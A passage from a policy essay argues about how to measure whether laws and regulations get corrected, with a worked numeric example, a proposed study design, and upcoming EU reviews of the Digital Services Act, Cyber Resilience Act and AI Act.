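The best-known examples are a poor basis for judging whether rules usually get corrected. People remember the Audio Home Recording Act because it failed, and they do not talk about rules that an agency quietly fixed. The share of rules that have never been updated is also an unreliable measure of how often mistakes get corrected. Suppose a government has 1,000 rules, and 300 turn out to be mistaken. If it corrects 250 of those and changes nothing else, 75% of its rules will never have been updated, although it has fixed 83% of its mistakes. If it instead corrects only 50 and makes pointless changes to 200 sound rules, the share is still 75%, but it has fixed only 17% of its mistakes.

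A better study would select rules by their date of enactment, regardless of how they turned out. For each rule, researchers would record what lawmakers had assumed, when evidence first showed the assumption to be wrong and how long the correction took. They would also count corrections made outside the original text. Congress dealt with some problems of digital copying in a separate law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, and agencies often correct a rule by ceasing to enforce it. Researchers would also need to measure how long comparable new laws took to pass, since the case for restraint depends on the difference between that time and the time a correction takes.

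Comparing laws with and without review clauses would be informative but tricky, because legislators tend to add such clauses where they already expect to make changes. Those laws might therefore change more often even if the reviews achieved nothing. A fairer test would look at whether laws change just after a scheduled review, and whether the changes follow from its findings.

The EU will soon supply some of this evidence. The Commission must evaluate the Digital Services Act as a whole by early 2027, and its first review of the Cyber Resilience Act, another of the eight laws, is due in 2030. The AI Act's high-risk duties are due to take effect on 2 December 2027. If the standards are late again and legislators postpone those duties a second time, the 2026 delay will look much less like learning. If the duties take effect and the Commission then changes the ones that do not work, citing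 what it has seen, Schrepel's doubts about a law already in force will be harder to sustain.
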